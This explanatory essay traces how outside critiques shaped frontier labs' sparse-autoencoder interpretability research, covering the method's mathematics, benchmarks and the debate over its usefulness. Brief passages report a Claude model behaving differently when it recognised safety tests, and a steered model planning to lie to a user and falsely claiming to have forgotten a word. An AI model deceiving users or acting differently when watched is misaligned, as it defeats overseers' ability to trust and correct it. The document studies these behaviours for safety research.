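# How frontier AI labs changed their interpretability research after outside criticism

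## What the labs were studying, and how to tell whether criticism changed it

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all have teams that use it to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Part of the appeal is safety, because a developer who could read a model's internal state might catch deception that doesn't show in its answers. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers outside these labs published a good deal of criticism of this work. Some of them argued against it, and others ran experiments in which the labs' favoured tools performed worse than ones that needed less computing power. The labs' research also changed over those years, but it is harder than it looks to tell how much the criticism caused the changes.

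In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, a method on which it had spent much of 2024, according to the company's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The link to outside criticism seems fairly plain, since Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the team members who announced the decision, cited outside papers among their reasons. They also cited a disappointing experiment of their own, so the papers may have changed the team's mind or only supported a view it had mostly reached already. Judging which requires some knowledge of what the method does and of what people inside the labs already knew about its weaknesses.

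### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A neuron is roughly one position in that list. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that, unlike brain scientists, researchers studying these models can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and watch what happens.

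Trying to understand a language model by noting what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

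The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect on purpose by training tiny networks to represent five concepts of varying importance with only two numbers. When all the concepts were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a number each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

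*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses an even smaller illustration, three colours in two dimensions, and here the arithmetic is easy to follow. Set the arrows 120 degrees apart:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

A token that expresses red at strength 2 then has the activation (2, 0). Neither number is "the red neuron", since the first rises for red and falls for both green and blue. If all three colours appear together at equal strength, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as for no colour at all. The scheme works only when the colours seldom appear together, which is what "sparse" means in this literature. Real models have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

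Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in toy networks, but said it was very unclear what to generalise from these to real networks. Everything that follows depends on the assumption that large language models do something similar.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the bet is right, the concepts are there in the activation, but as directions that nobody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for them. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

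$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder turns it into a longer list $h$, whose entries are the latents (many papers call them features). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder approximates the activation from the nonzero latents. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction, and the biases $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets. Training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of the latents. The researcher chooses $\lambda$.

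Suppose training has already found the three colour arrows, the biases are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The input is (2, 0.2), a red token with a little noise. The encoder compares it with each arrow and gets 2 for red, −0.83 for green and −1.17 for blue. ReLU changes the negative values to zero, leaving (2, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the red arrow by 2 and returns (2, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the loss is 0.24. Two numbers that were hard to read have become three, only one of which is nonzero. A person can label that one "red" after looking through the texts that activate it.

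(One technical catch: the arrows need a fixed length, or the penalty needs to take their length into account. Otherwise training could shrink every latent and stretch every arrow to compensate, and the penalty would fall for no good reason.)

Real versions are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used up to about 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token.

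### Probes, steering vectors and baselines

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced a simpler tool, the linear probe. The researcher collects labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the model's activations, and fits one weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. This takes little compute, but it finds only concepts that someone thought to label. Because a probe detects correlation, it can also find a concept in an activation even if the model doesn't use it.

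Steering vectors change a model's behaviour instead of reading its state. Researchers usually make one by running the model on two contrasting texts and subtracting one activation from the other, then add some multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it runs. Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising when it was taking a safety test. According to Google DeepMind, when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation", made from a single pair of prompts, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 percent. The directions in a sparse autoencoder can also serve as steering vectors, so researchers can compare the two methods.

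That makes the simpler method a baseline, which a new method that takes more resources ought to beat on the same task. A detector of harmful requests built from latents that is right 95 percent of the time is less impressive if a linear probe is right 99 percent of the time (these figures are invented). The comparison needs some care because a probe is trained on labels and an autoencoder isn't, so a win for the probe on familiar data would be unsurprising. Smith and colleagues therefore cared most about an out-of-distribution test, which used kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) that were missing from the training examples. They had expected the latents to have an advantage there. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* complained that relatively few studies had rigorously compared their methods with standard baselines, and that most relied on reconstruction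 error and similar measures.

### Why a low loss proves little

Reconstruction error and sparsity are easy to measure, and for a couple of years a better autoencoder mostly meant one with lower error at the same sparsity. But a decomposition can do well on both measures and still be useless to a person or misrepresent the model.

In the extreme case, an autoencoder has one latent for every activation it will ever receive. It reconstructs each activation perfectly with exactly one latent active, but researchers learn nothing from it because its dictionary is just a copy of the data. Karvonen and colleagues make this point with an autoencoder of infinite width.

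A more ordinary failure, feature absorption, is caused by the sparsity penalty itself. Every pig is a mammal, so a faithful dictionary would activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent for a pig. If their directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing along the diagonal rebuilds the same activation at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a "pig and hence mammal" latent plus a "mammal" latent that stays off for pigs. Similarly, a latent for words that begin with S may fire on 95 percent of them and miss the rest for no visible reason.

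Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model to check an autoencoder's results against. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore generated synthetic activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, some common and most rare, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave four types of autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, which would be respectable on a real model. Three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the best found 43 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Synthetic data may be harder or easier than real activations, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the correct concepts.

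Another worry is that latents describe the text and not the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the scores for reconstruction and for how well another AI could explain the latents were close to those for trained models. The latents still differed in ways the standard scores did not capture. Those from the random models were tied more to single tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. Intervening on the model is a better check. When Bricken and colleagues switched off a latent for Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text.

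Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 autoencoders and found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably bring gains on practical tasks. The Matryoshka autoencoder, for example, scored slightly worse on the usual measures but was much better at separating concepts. However, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that at some settings two of the scores in their benchmark fall as an autoencoder trains, as if training made it worse.

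The labs were probably already aware of much of this. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they had searched for some time for a measure of whether the autoencoder was working and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". Templeton and colleagues called their training objective only a proxy for what they wanted. A January 2025 review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stated that sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability. Its many authors include people from both Anthropic and DeepMind, although the review states that it does not represent each author's views on every point.

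### Four questions about influence

A critique counts as outside if at least its lead author did not work for the lab concerned. Labs publish their decisions and seldom the discussions behind them, so the evidence that such a critique had an effect is nearly always indirect. Four questions help to sort it:

1. Did the criticism come before the change?
2. Does the lab name it as a reason?
3. Does the change match the criticism?
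4. What else could explain the change?

The order of events can rule out influence, but a lab changing course after a criticism is only weak evidence that the criticism caused the change. Korznikov and colleagues cite ten works dated 2025 in a single paragraph summarizing complaints about sparse autoencoders. With criticism that frequent, even a lab that ignored it all would change course shortly after some critical paper. People inside and outside the labs also train the same kind of autoencoder and run into the same failures, so a lab may be responding to its own results, with the outsiders just publishing first.

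Publication dates are also a poor guide to when a lab learned of a criticism. In March 2025, DeepMind's team cited, among other papers, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. The paper counts as outside criticism because of its lead author, but two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed the DeepMind announcement, so part of the team would have known the findings before publication.

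A lab's own statement is better evidence. If a lab names an outside critique as a reason for a change, the influence is documented. Smith and colleagues are unusually specific. They call their own result disheartening but not enough to make them change direction, and then cite what others had found. Even so, a lab may cite a critic out of courtesy, or to make a decision easier to defend afterward. Silence is even weaker evidence, since a company may take a critic's advice without giving credit.

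It also matters whether the change fits the criticism. If critics show that latents do worse than linear probes at classifying text, adding a probe to the lab's next experiment addresses that criticism, but releasing a new visualisation tool the same month does not. Specific criticism is easier to trace than general criticism. If a lab is told to "compare it with a linear probe" and does so, the comparison is easy to recognise in its later papers, whereas almost anything it does next could count as being "more rigorous".

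The hardest part of judging whether criticism changed a lab's research is weighing the other explanations, because several can be true at once. The lab's own experiments may have failed, or more capable models may have made other questions more interesting. A lab that believes time is short may favour work that produces useful results soon. A line of research can also end because two or three people leave. Google DeepMind cites several reasons for its later change of strategy: more capable models, disappointing progress by itself and others, and a real chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) within two to five years. It also credits academics and safety researchers with helping it reach its conclusions. We can't observe what would have happened in 2025 without the critics, so we can only judge how much of the change the other causes would have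 produced on their own.

Whether a critique was influential is also a separate question from whether it was right. *AxBench* (2025), another paper DeepMind's team cited, reported that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. If the later result holds up, that won't change any effect *AxBench* had on decisions in March 2025.

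## 2023 to January 2025: the labs invest in sparse autoencoders, and early critics ask for useful results

Researchers outside the big labs helped develop the sparse autoencoder. After Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition, researchers elsewhere published interim reports on using autoencoders to undo it. A group led by Hoagy Cunningham had completed a manuscript by the time Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs in October 2023, and the Anthropic team acknowledged that work as independent. Cunningham was also an author on Anthropic's next major paper, in May 2024. The labs' main contribution in this period was to train sparse autoencoders at a scale outsiders could not afford.

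### From one layer to a commercial model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model, roughly the simplest that nobody could explain. They trained dictionaries on it and examined one, with 4,096 latents, in detail. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent. No single neuron picked out Arabic script as this latent did.

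The researchers measured how much of the layer a dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model became at predicting text. The dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79 percent of the benefit the layer normally provides, and one of 131,072 preserved 94.5 percent. They also ran the method on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. Many of those latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues ran a much larger version of this control in 2025.

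When Anthropic announced the result, it said that for the first time it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". If that was right, the obvious next step was to build a larger sparse autoencoder.

Google DeepMind was also investing in sparse autoencoders. In an April 2024 progress update, its interpretability team gave its two main goals as scaling them to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The update reported mixed results. The team could sometimes improve a steering vector by rebuilding it from latents, but in other cases struggled to. It found that Anthropic's "ghost grads", a training trick for reviving latents that have stopped activating, did worse than an older technique until the team modified it. The team also had trouble testing autoencoders on small artificial models. DeepMind's researchers were publishing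 these negative results about details of the method while they were scaling it up, a year before they cut back their work on it.

Anthropic published its scaled-up version on 21 May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was selling at the time. The best-known latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. For a while, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude altered in this way.

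Other latents were more obviously relevant to safety. Some responded to security holes in code, and others to flattery, deception or biological weapons. When the researchers turned up a latent for secrecy and gave the model a scratchpad, it planned to lie to the user. In another test, they told the model to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed that it had. When they turned up a latent for internal conflict, the model revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget it.

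The larger dictionaries made finer distinctions. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. But 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million that did.

In June, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Three competing companies now had teams working on the technique, and two had run it on their own large commercial models.

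### What the labs conceded

Templeton and colleagues raised many of the likely criticisms of their Claude 3 Sonnet paper in the paper itself. They wrote that they had not shown any of the latents to be "actually useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful. They also warned that a latent for deception is weak evidence about whether a model deceives, since any model trained on a lot of fiction will represent the idea of lying.

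The researchers also thought they had found only a small part of what the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how common it was in the data. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. They guessed that their set of latents was orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding a full set for every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude.

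Some of the other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power:

- A concept may be spread over several layers, in which case an autoencoder trained on one layer sees only part of it. Templeton and colleagues called this cross-layer superposition and did not know how to solve it.
- Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, may also store many things on top of one another. An autoencoder trained on the activations between layers does not untangle them.
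- Packing many concepts into a small space also creates accidental connections between them, which makes it harder to trace how one concept leads to another.
- The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how active its latents are.

The last of these, shrinkage, appears in the colour example from the previous section, where a red token had strength 2 and λ was 0.1. The autoencoder gets a slightly lower loss by outputting 1.95 for red, because the saving on the penalty is larger than the added reconstruction error. It therefore learns to understate red's strength even when it has found exactly the right direction.

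In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues compared latents with a simpler method. They took seven cases in which steering with a latent had worked and tried to get the same effect with ordinary steering vectors, each made from one or two positive and negative examples. The simple vectors worked as well in two cases and failed in five. The setup favored the autoencoder, because the researchers had chosen cases where the latent succeeded and had used very little data to make the simple vectors. They acknowledged that with more examples the simple vectors might do as well or better, and they left a rigorous comparison to future work.

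Seven months after its "engineering rather than science" announcement, the same team described some of its problems as fundamental and in need of new research. Its view changed as a result of its own attempt to scale the method.

In July 2024, Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, published an essay called "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed by the difficulty of turning millions of understandable parts into an understanding of the whole. He thought researchers had since made very significant progress on superposition with sparse autoencoders, and that this had revealed five more obstacles. After overcoming those, he wrote, researchers would still have to understand the network itself. He was still optimistic, partly because researchers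 could work on the obstacles in parallel.

In a companion note, Olah was more pessimistic. Claude had learned about individual coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, but the dictionary had latents for only some of the city's neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood contains a hundred such places, the model has at least a hundred times more concepts than the dictionary had found. Olah compared the missing concepts to dark matter and thought the rarest might be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough in efficiency.

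Doubts about the underlying theory also came from inside the labs. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team published *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, noting that it expressed a personal view and not the team's position. By January 2025, when lab researchers and outsiders co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, it was hard to attribute such criticism to just one of the two groups.

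### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher outside the labs, had been arguing that interpretability research should produce tools that engineers would choose to use. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a prediction market based on the list, preserves his reasons for each. The Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out about two weeks later, and he scored it against his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

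| What the paper might contain | Casper's probability | Did it, according to Casper? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates a latent and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model through its latents, with better results than standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
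| Showing that a model with the autoencoder inserted loses abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand deliberate disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
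| Making arbitrary edits to a model, not chosen because a suitable latent existed | 5% | No |

The first three had happened before in published research, so Casper expected to see them again. He was interested in whether the rest would appear, especially whether a sparse autoencoder would beat whatever an engineer would otherwise use. He wanted it compared with screening the training data for removing a harmful behaviour, and with an autoencoder that has no sparsity penalty for detecting unusual inputs.

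Casper's scoring rule gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did that he had given probability *p*, and took away *p* points for each thing it did not do. The three successes earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures lost 1 point, for a total of −0.74. The total is negative because Casper expected the paper to do 3.74 of the ten things on average, and it did three.

That is a rather weak basis for his claim that the paper underperformed. If the seven unlikely items were independent, his own probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none of them would happen. The paper achieved all the items he thought likely and none he thought unlikely, so it was more or less what he had predicted. The list also mixes different kinds of achievement. Casper noted that the items about fine-tuning and lost abilities would not really count as interpretability, since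 neither requires understanding what a latent means.

The list is more useful as a statement of what would have impressed a sceptic. Traders on Manifold bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three had already been achieved, so five more were needed. The person running the market resolved it to "no" in June 2025, but seems to have presumed that nobody had succeeded and given others a short time to object.

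### Selected examples and "safety washing"

Casper praised the paper's experiments as brilliant and did not think that research on sparse autoencoders was misguided. But he objected that Anthropic kept publishing what he called streetlight demonstrations, which test methods where success is easy to show. In these demonstrations, researchers find a latent that looks meaningful, turn it up, and show that the model behaves accordingly. This proves that some latents work as expected, but an engineer who needs to fix a particular fault still doesn't know whether the right latent will exist, or whether fine-tuning would have been quicker.

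The charge of selecting examples is fair for much of the paper, and Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged the practice themselves. Bricken and colleagues called their detailed examples "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and Templeton and colleagues said something similar about one of theirs. But Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and an AI model could explain the latents significantly better. This result at least partly answers the objection that only the selected examples make sense, but it doesn't address the objection about usefulness. Heap and colleagues also later cast doubt on automated scores of this kind.

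Casper also questioned Anthropic's motives. He thought the company overstated its experimental results with sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and that the paper should have cited earlier work on how convincing examples can mislead. He wrote that peer review normally catches such problems, but that Anthropic didn't take part in it. The company and its employees promoted each paper heavily, and he suspected it had arranged for a *New York Times* article to appear alongside this one. He had begun to wonder whether the programme was better explained as practical safety work or as "safety washing", meaning research that earns a company a reputation for safety without making its products safer.

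Casper's most striking evidence was a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The firm had made the same claim in a letter to President Biden. Casper thought that publicity for interpretability had helped produce the memo.

Readers disputed this part most. One commenter replied that Anthropic's interpretability team had made some dubious claims about safety but had been clear that the problem was far from solved, and pointed to the paper's admission that the training objective might be missing what mattered. *EIS XIII* records that the same commenter quoted Olah as saying in that day's *New York Times* article that there were "lots of other challenges ahead". Another blamed the investors, and a third noted that two people connected with the letter to Biden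 had since admitted that the claim was false. Casper conceded that these points were basically fair, but still thought researchers should write defensively to make their work harder to misuse.

Judging from that exchange, I think he had less reason to blame Anthropic than he first suggested, but no one could settle the question of motives from someone else's memo.

Other readers defended the research itself. One thought it important to know whether the method works on large models, and said that independent researchers could run many of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. That commenter was content for Anthropic to establish one thing at a time, but would side with Casper if another year passed without significant progress on testing the approach's robustness. Another asked why the steering demonstrations didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that, for a proper test,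 researchers would choose a list of edits in advance and then check whether the autoencoder could make them. He also said that the paper had no baseline for its edits. This overlooks the seven cases in the appendix, though they were not really the comparison he had in mind.

Some commenters were harsher than Casper. One wrote that outsiders systematically overrated Anthropic's interpretability papers and that the team could do more to prevent this. Another looked through the examples for a latent about dangerous AI and found text plainly on that subject among its weakest activations. An alarm that used this latent and ignored activations below a threshold would therefore miss real cases.

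### What the critics added

Two months after that last comment, Anthropic published a test of this weakness. Its researchers had Claude search 160,000 snippets of text for four concepts from the May paper, then checked how often the matching latents activated. The search found too little text about the Golden Gate Bridge to be useful. For the other concepts, the latents did not match their labels perfectly, and several seemed to share a broad topic. The test probably would have happened without the criticism, although its timing and subject fit a response to it. Templeton and colleagues had already written in May that they had trouble measuring this and would leave it to future work.

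The same difficulty applies to most of what the critics said in 2024. Anthropic had already admitted that its measures were imperfect, that its dictionaries were incomplete and that it had not shown its latents to be useful for safety. Since Casper's post came out on the same day as the paper, it can't have prompted those admissions. (He did say that members of the team already knew of the general criticism, so earlier versions of it may have had some effect.)

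The critics differed from Anthropic mainly over what to do next. Anthropic worried most about obstacles to a complete account of the network, such as missing concepts and superposition across layers. A researcher working on those obstacles would build larger and better dictionaries. A researcher following Casper's list would pick a task, find the best existing method for it, and check whether the autoencoder does better. A dictionary could improve on every limit Anthropic listed and still do worse than the existing method.

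Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, added a more revealing way to measure reconstruction error. He estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a language model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He suspected that the way papers reported their results helped to hide this. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and rises to 10 when researchers delete a layer's output. An autoencoder that brings it back to 2.4 has recovered 95 percent of the difference, which sounds excellent, but getting from 2.4 to 2.0 may account for most of the cost of training the model. (These figures are invented, and Bushnaq's own estimate extrapolates from general trends in how models improve with computing power.)

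In one case from 2024, Anthropic named an outside paper as a reason for changing its mind, on an issue unrelated to baselines. Engels and colleagues had argued that some concepts take up more than one dimension. Olah wrote in July that their work had helped his team realise that its account of the theory was unclear. The 2022 definition had combined two ideas, that each concept is a single direction and that concepts can be added and scaled. Olah kept the second and dropped the first. This did not threaten the programme, because he expected most existing work to adapt to multidimensional concepts with little change.

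## Late 2024 and early 2025: outside comparisons find simpler methods ahead

In the spring of 2024, few people outside the large labs could have run the tests Casper wanted. Sparse autoencoders for modern language models are expensive to train, and Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their largest ones on models whose weights they keep private. That August, Google DeepMind publicly released a large set of trained autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. By March 2025, three groups of researchers had used them to compare sparse autoencoders with other methods, and the autoencoders mostly performed worse. DeepMind's interpretability team cited all three studies when it cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

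### Gemma Scope

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions trained at different levels of sparsity. They cover every layer of the Gemma 2 models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main set has over 30 million latents, though many probably overlap. Training took more than a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (over 22 million gigabytes) of activations on disk. A university group could hardly have done this, but it could download the weights for free and test the results on modest hardware.

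The design also fixed shrinkage, the tendency of autoencoders to understate how active their latents are. Gemma Scope's penalty depends only on how many latents are active, not on how strongly they activate. In the colour example, the red latent now adds 0.1 to the penalty whether it outputs 2 or 1.95, so the penalty no longer pushes the output down to 1.95. The autoencoder also learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

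DeepMind's researchers were fairly modest about their release, calling sparse autoencoders an immature technique and noting that nobody agreed on how to measure the quality of one. Before most of the outside criticism appeared, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had invited it in a list of open problems for outsiders to work on. Under one heading, he proposed using autoencoders for real tasks "compared to fair baselines", and suggested detecting jailbreaks and comparing latents with ordinary steering vectors. The first question under another heading, "Red-teaming SAEs", was whether autoencoders find a model's true concepts at all.

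### Removing knowledge from a model

A developer might want a language model to forget dangerous information before release. Fine-tuning can suppress this information, but it is hard to tell what has changed inside the model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried a method that people could inspect. They looked for the sparse autoencoder latents for a hazardous subject and suppressed them.

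They worked with two small Gemma chat models, using Gemma Scope for the newer one and training their own autoencoder for the older one. They tested the models on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Because a model can get a quarter of these right by guessing, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for the older model.

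For the main comparison, they looked for latents that were often active on hazardous text and rarely active on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these became active, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number, because setting it to zero was ineffective. In one case they examined closely, the model still gave the correct answer with more than 99 percent probability after they set a relevant latent to zero. The model became just as confident in a wrong answer only when they lowered the latent to about −20.

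The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and leave them alone on ordinary text. Both methods could make the newer model fail a similar share of the hazardous questions. The autoencoder method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but seemed to do less damage to its general ability to predict text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening on them would have to improve a great deal.

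A further experiment raised doubts about what the latents contributed. The researchers still used the chosen latents as detectors, but when one became active, they pushed the model in the direction of a different, random latent. This worked much worse on the newer model, as expected if the choice of direction mattered, but about as well as the original method on the older model. Almost any large push may have been enough to confuse the older model once the subject was recognised. If so, the latents were useful there only for recognising the subject, which a linear probe can also do.

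The test had weaknesses that affect both methods. In 39 of the 172 questions, the older model chose the correct answer in every ordering of the options even when the researchers left out the question. The options contained clues, since the longest one was correct 42 percent of the time. After RMU, the older model oddly answered "A" to 62 percent of the questions. The autoencoder method changes only the activations as the model runs and leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it offers no protection once someone else has a copy of the model.

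### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and six colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran a much broader comparison in January 2025. Their benchmark, *AxBench*, tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can make a model write about it. They used two layers in each of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models, with 500 concepts per layer.

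The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with AI-written descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. This seems to favor the autoencoders, because every concept was supposed to have its own latent. For each concept, the researchers had another AI model write 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included misleading examples that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

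They scored detection by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the method gives a random text containing the concept a higher score than a random text without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

For steering, the model answered ordinary requests while one of the methods pushed it towards the concept. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points apiece for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A model that can only talk about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score poorly when asked for a recipe.

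These are the averages over the two models and four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an AI model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheap standard method | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the Stanford group's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
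| Latent chosen by its Neuronpedia description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference between average activations is an ordinary steering vector made from many examples instead of a single pair. It beat the autoencoder on both tests, though its lead in steering was modest. It steered better than the autoencoder on about 59 percent of concepts, while prompting did so on 94.5 percent.

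The benchmark paper's title says that "even simple baselines" outperform sparse autoencoders, but this was only partly true for steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection, but it and several other methods trained on labelled examples steered worse than the autoencoder. On the larger model, no method that works on activations came close to prompting, so the result was almost as discouraging for steering vectors in general as it was for sparse autoencoders.

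Much of the autoencoder's poor detection score came from the descriptions. When Wu, Arora and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Often, it seems, a useful latent was there and Neuronpedia had attached the description to the wrong one, or had described it badly. They acknowledged this themselves, writing that the descriptions tend to be about single tokens and to miss more abstract ideas. But even the better latents only about equalled a program that counts words, and choosing them this way didn't improve steering. (In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen came close to the LoRA score with a more elaborate way of choosing latents, as they report in *Steering LLMs?*)

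The comparison also favoured methods that need labelled examples, because *AxBench* doesn't score methods on finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. The Stanford group had its own method to promote, ReFT-r1, which did better than every other steering vector. That is a reason to look carefully at the setup, but it doesn't explain why prompting did so well.

### Probing in difficult conditions

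If latents correspond to concepts, they should help a classifier when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. An ordinary linear probe has to find the right combination of several thousand numbers, and with only a few examples it may fit a chance pattern in the data. A probe that uses a handful of meaningful latents has fewer such patterns to fit. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels at MIT led a study of whether latents help in practice.

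Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets in which each text has a yes-or-no label, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the main ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with another group's open dictionaries.

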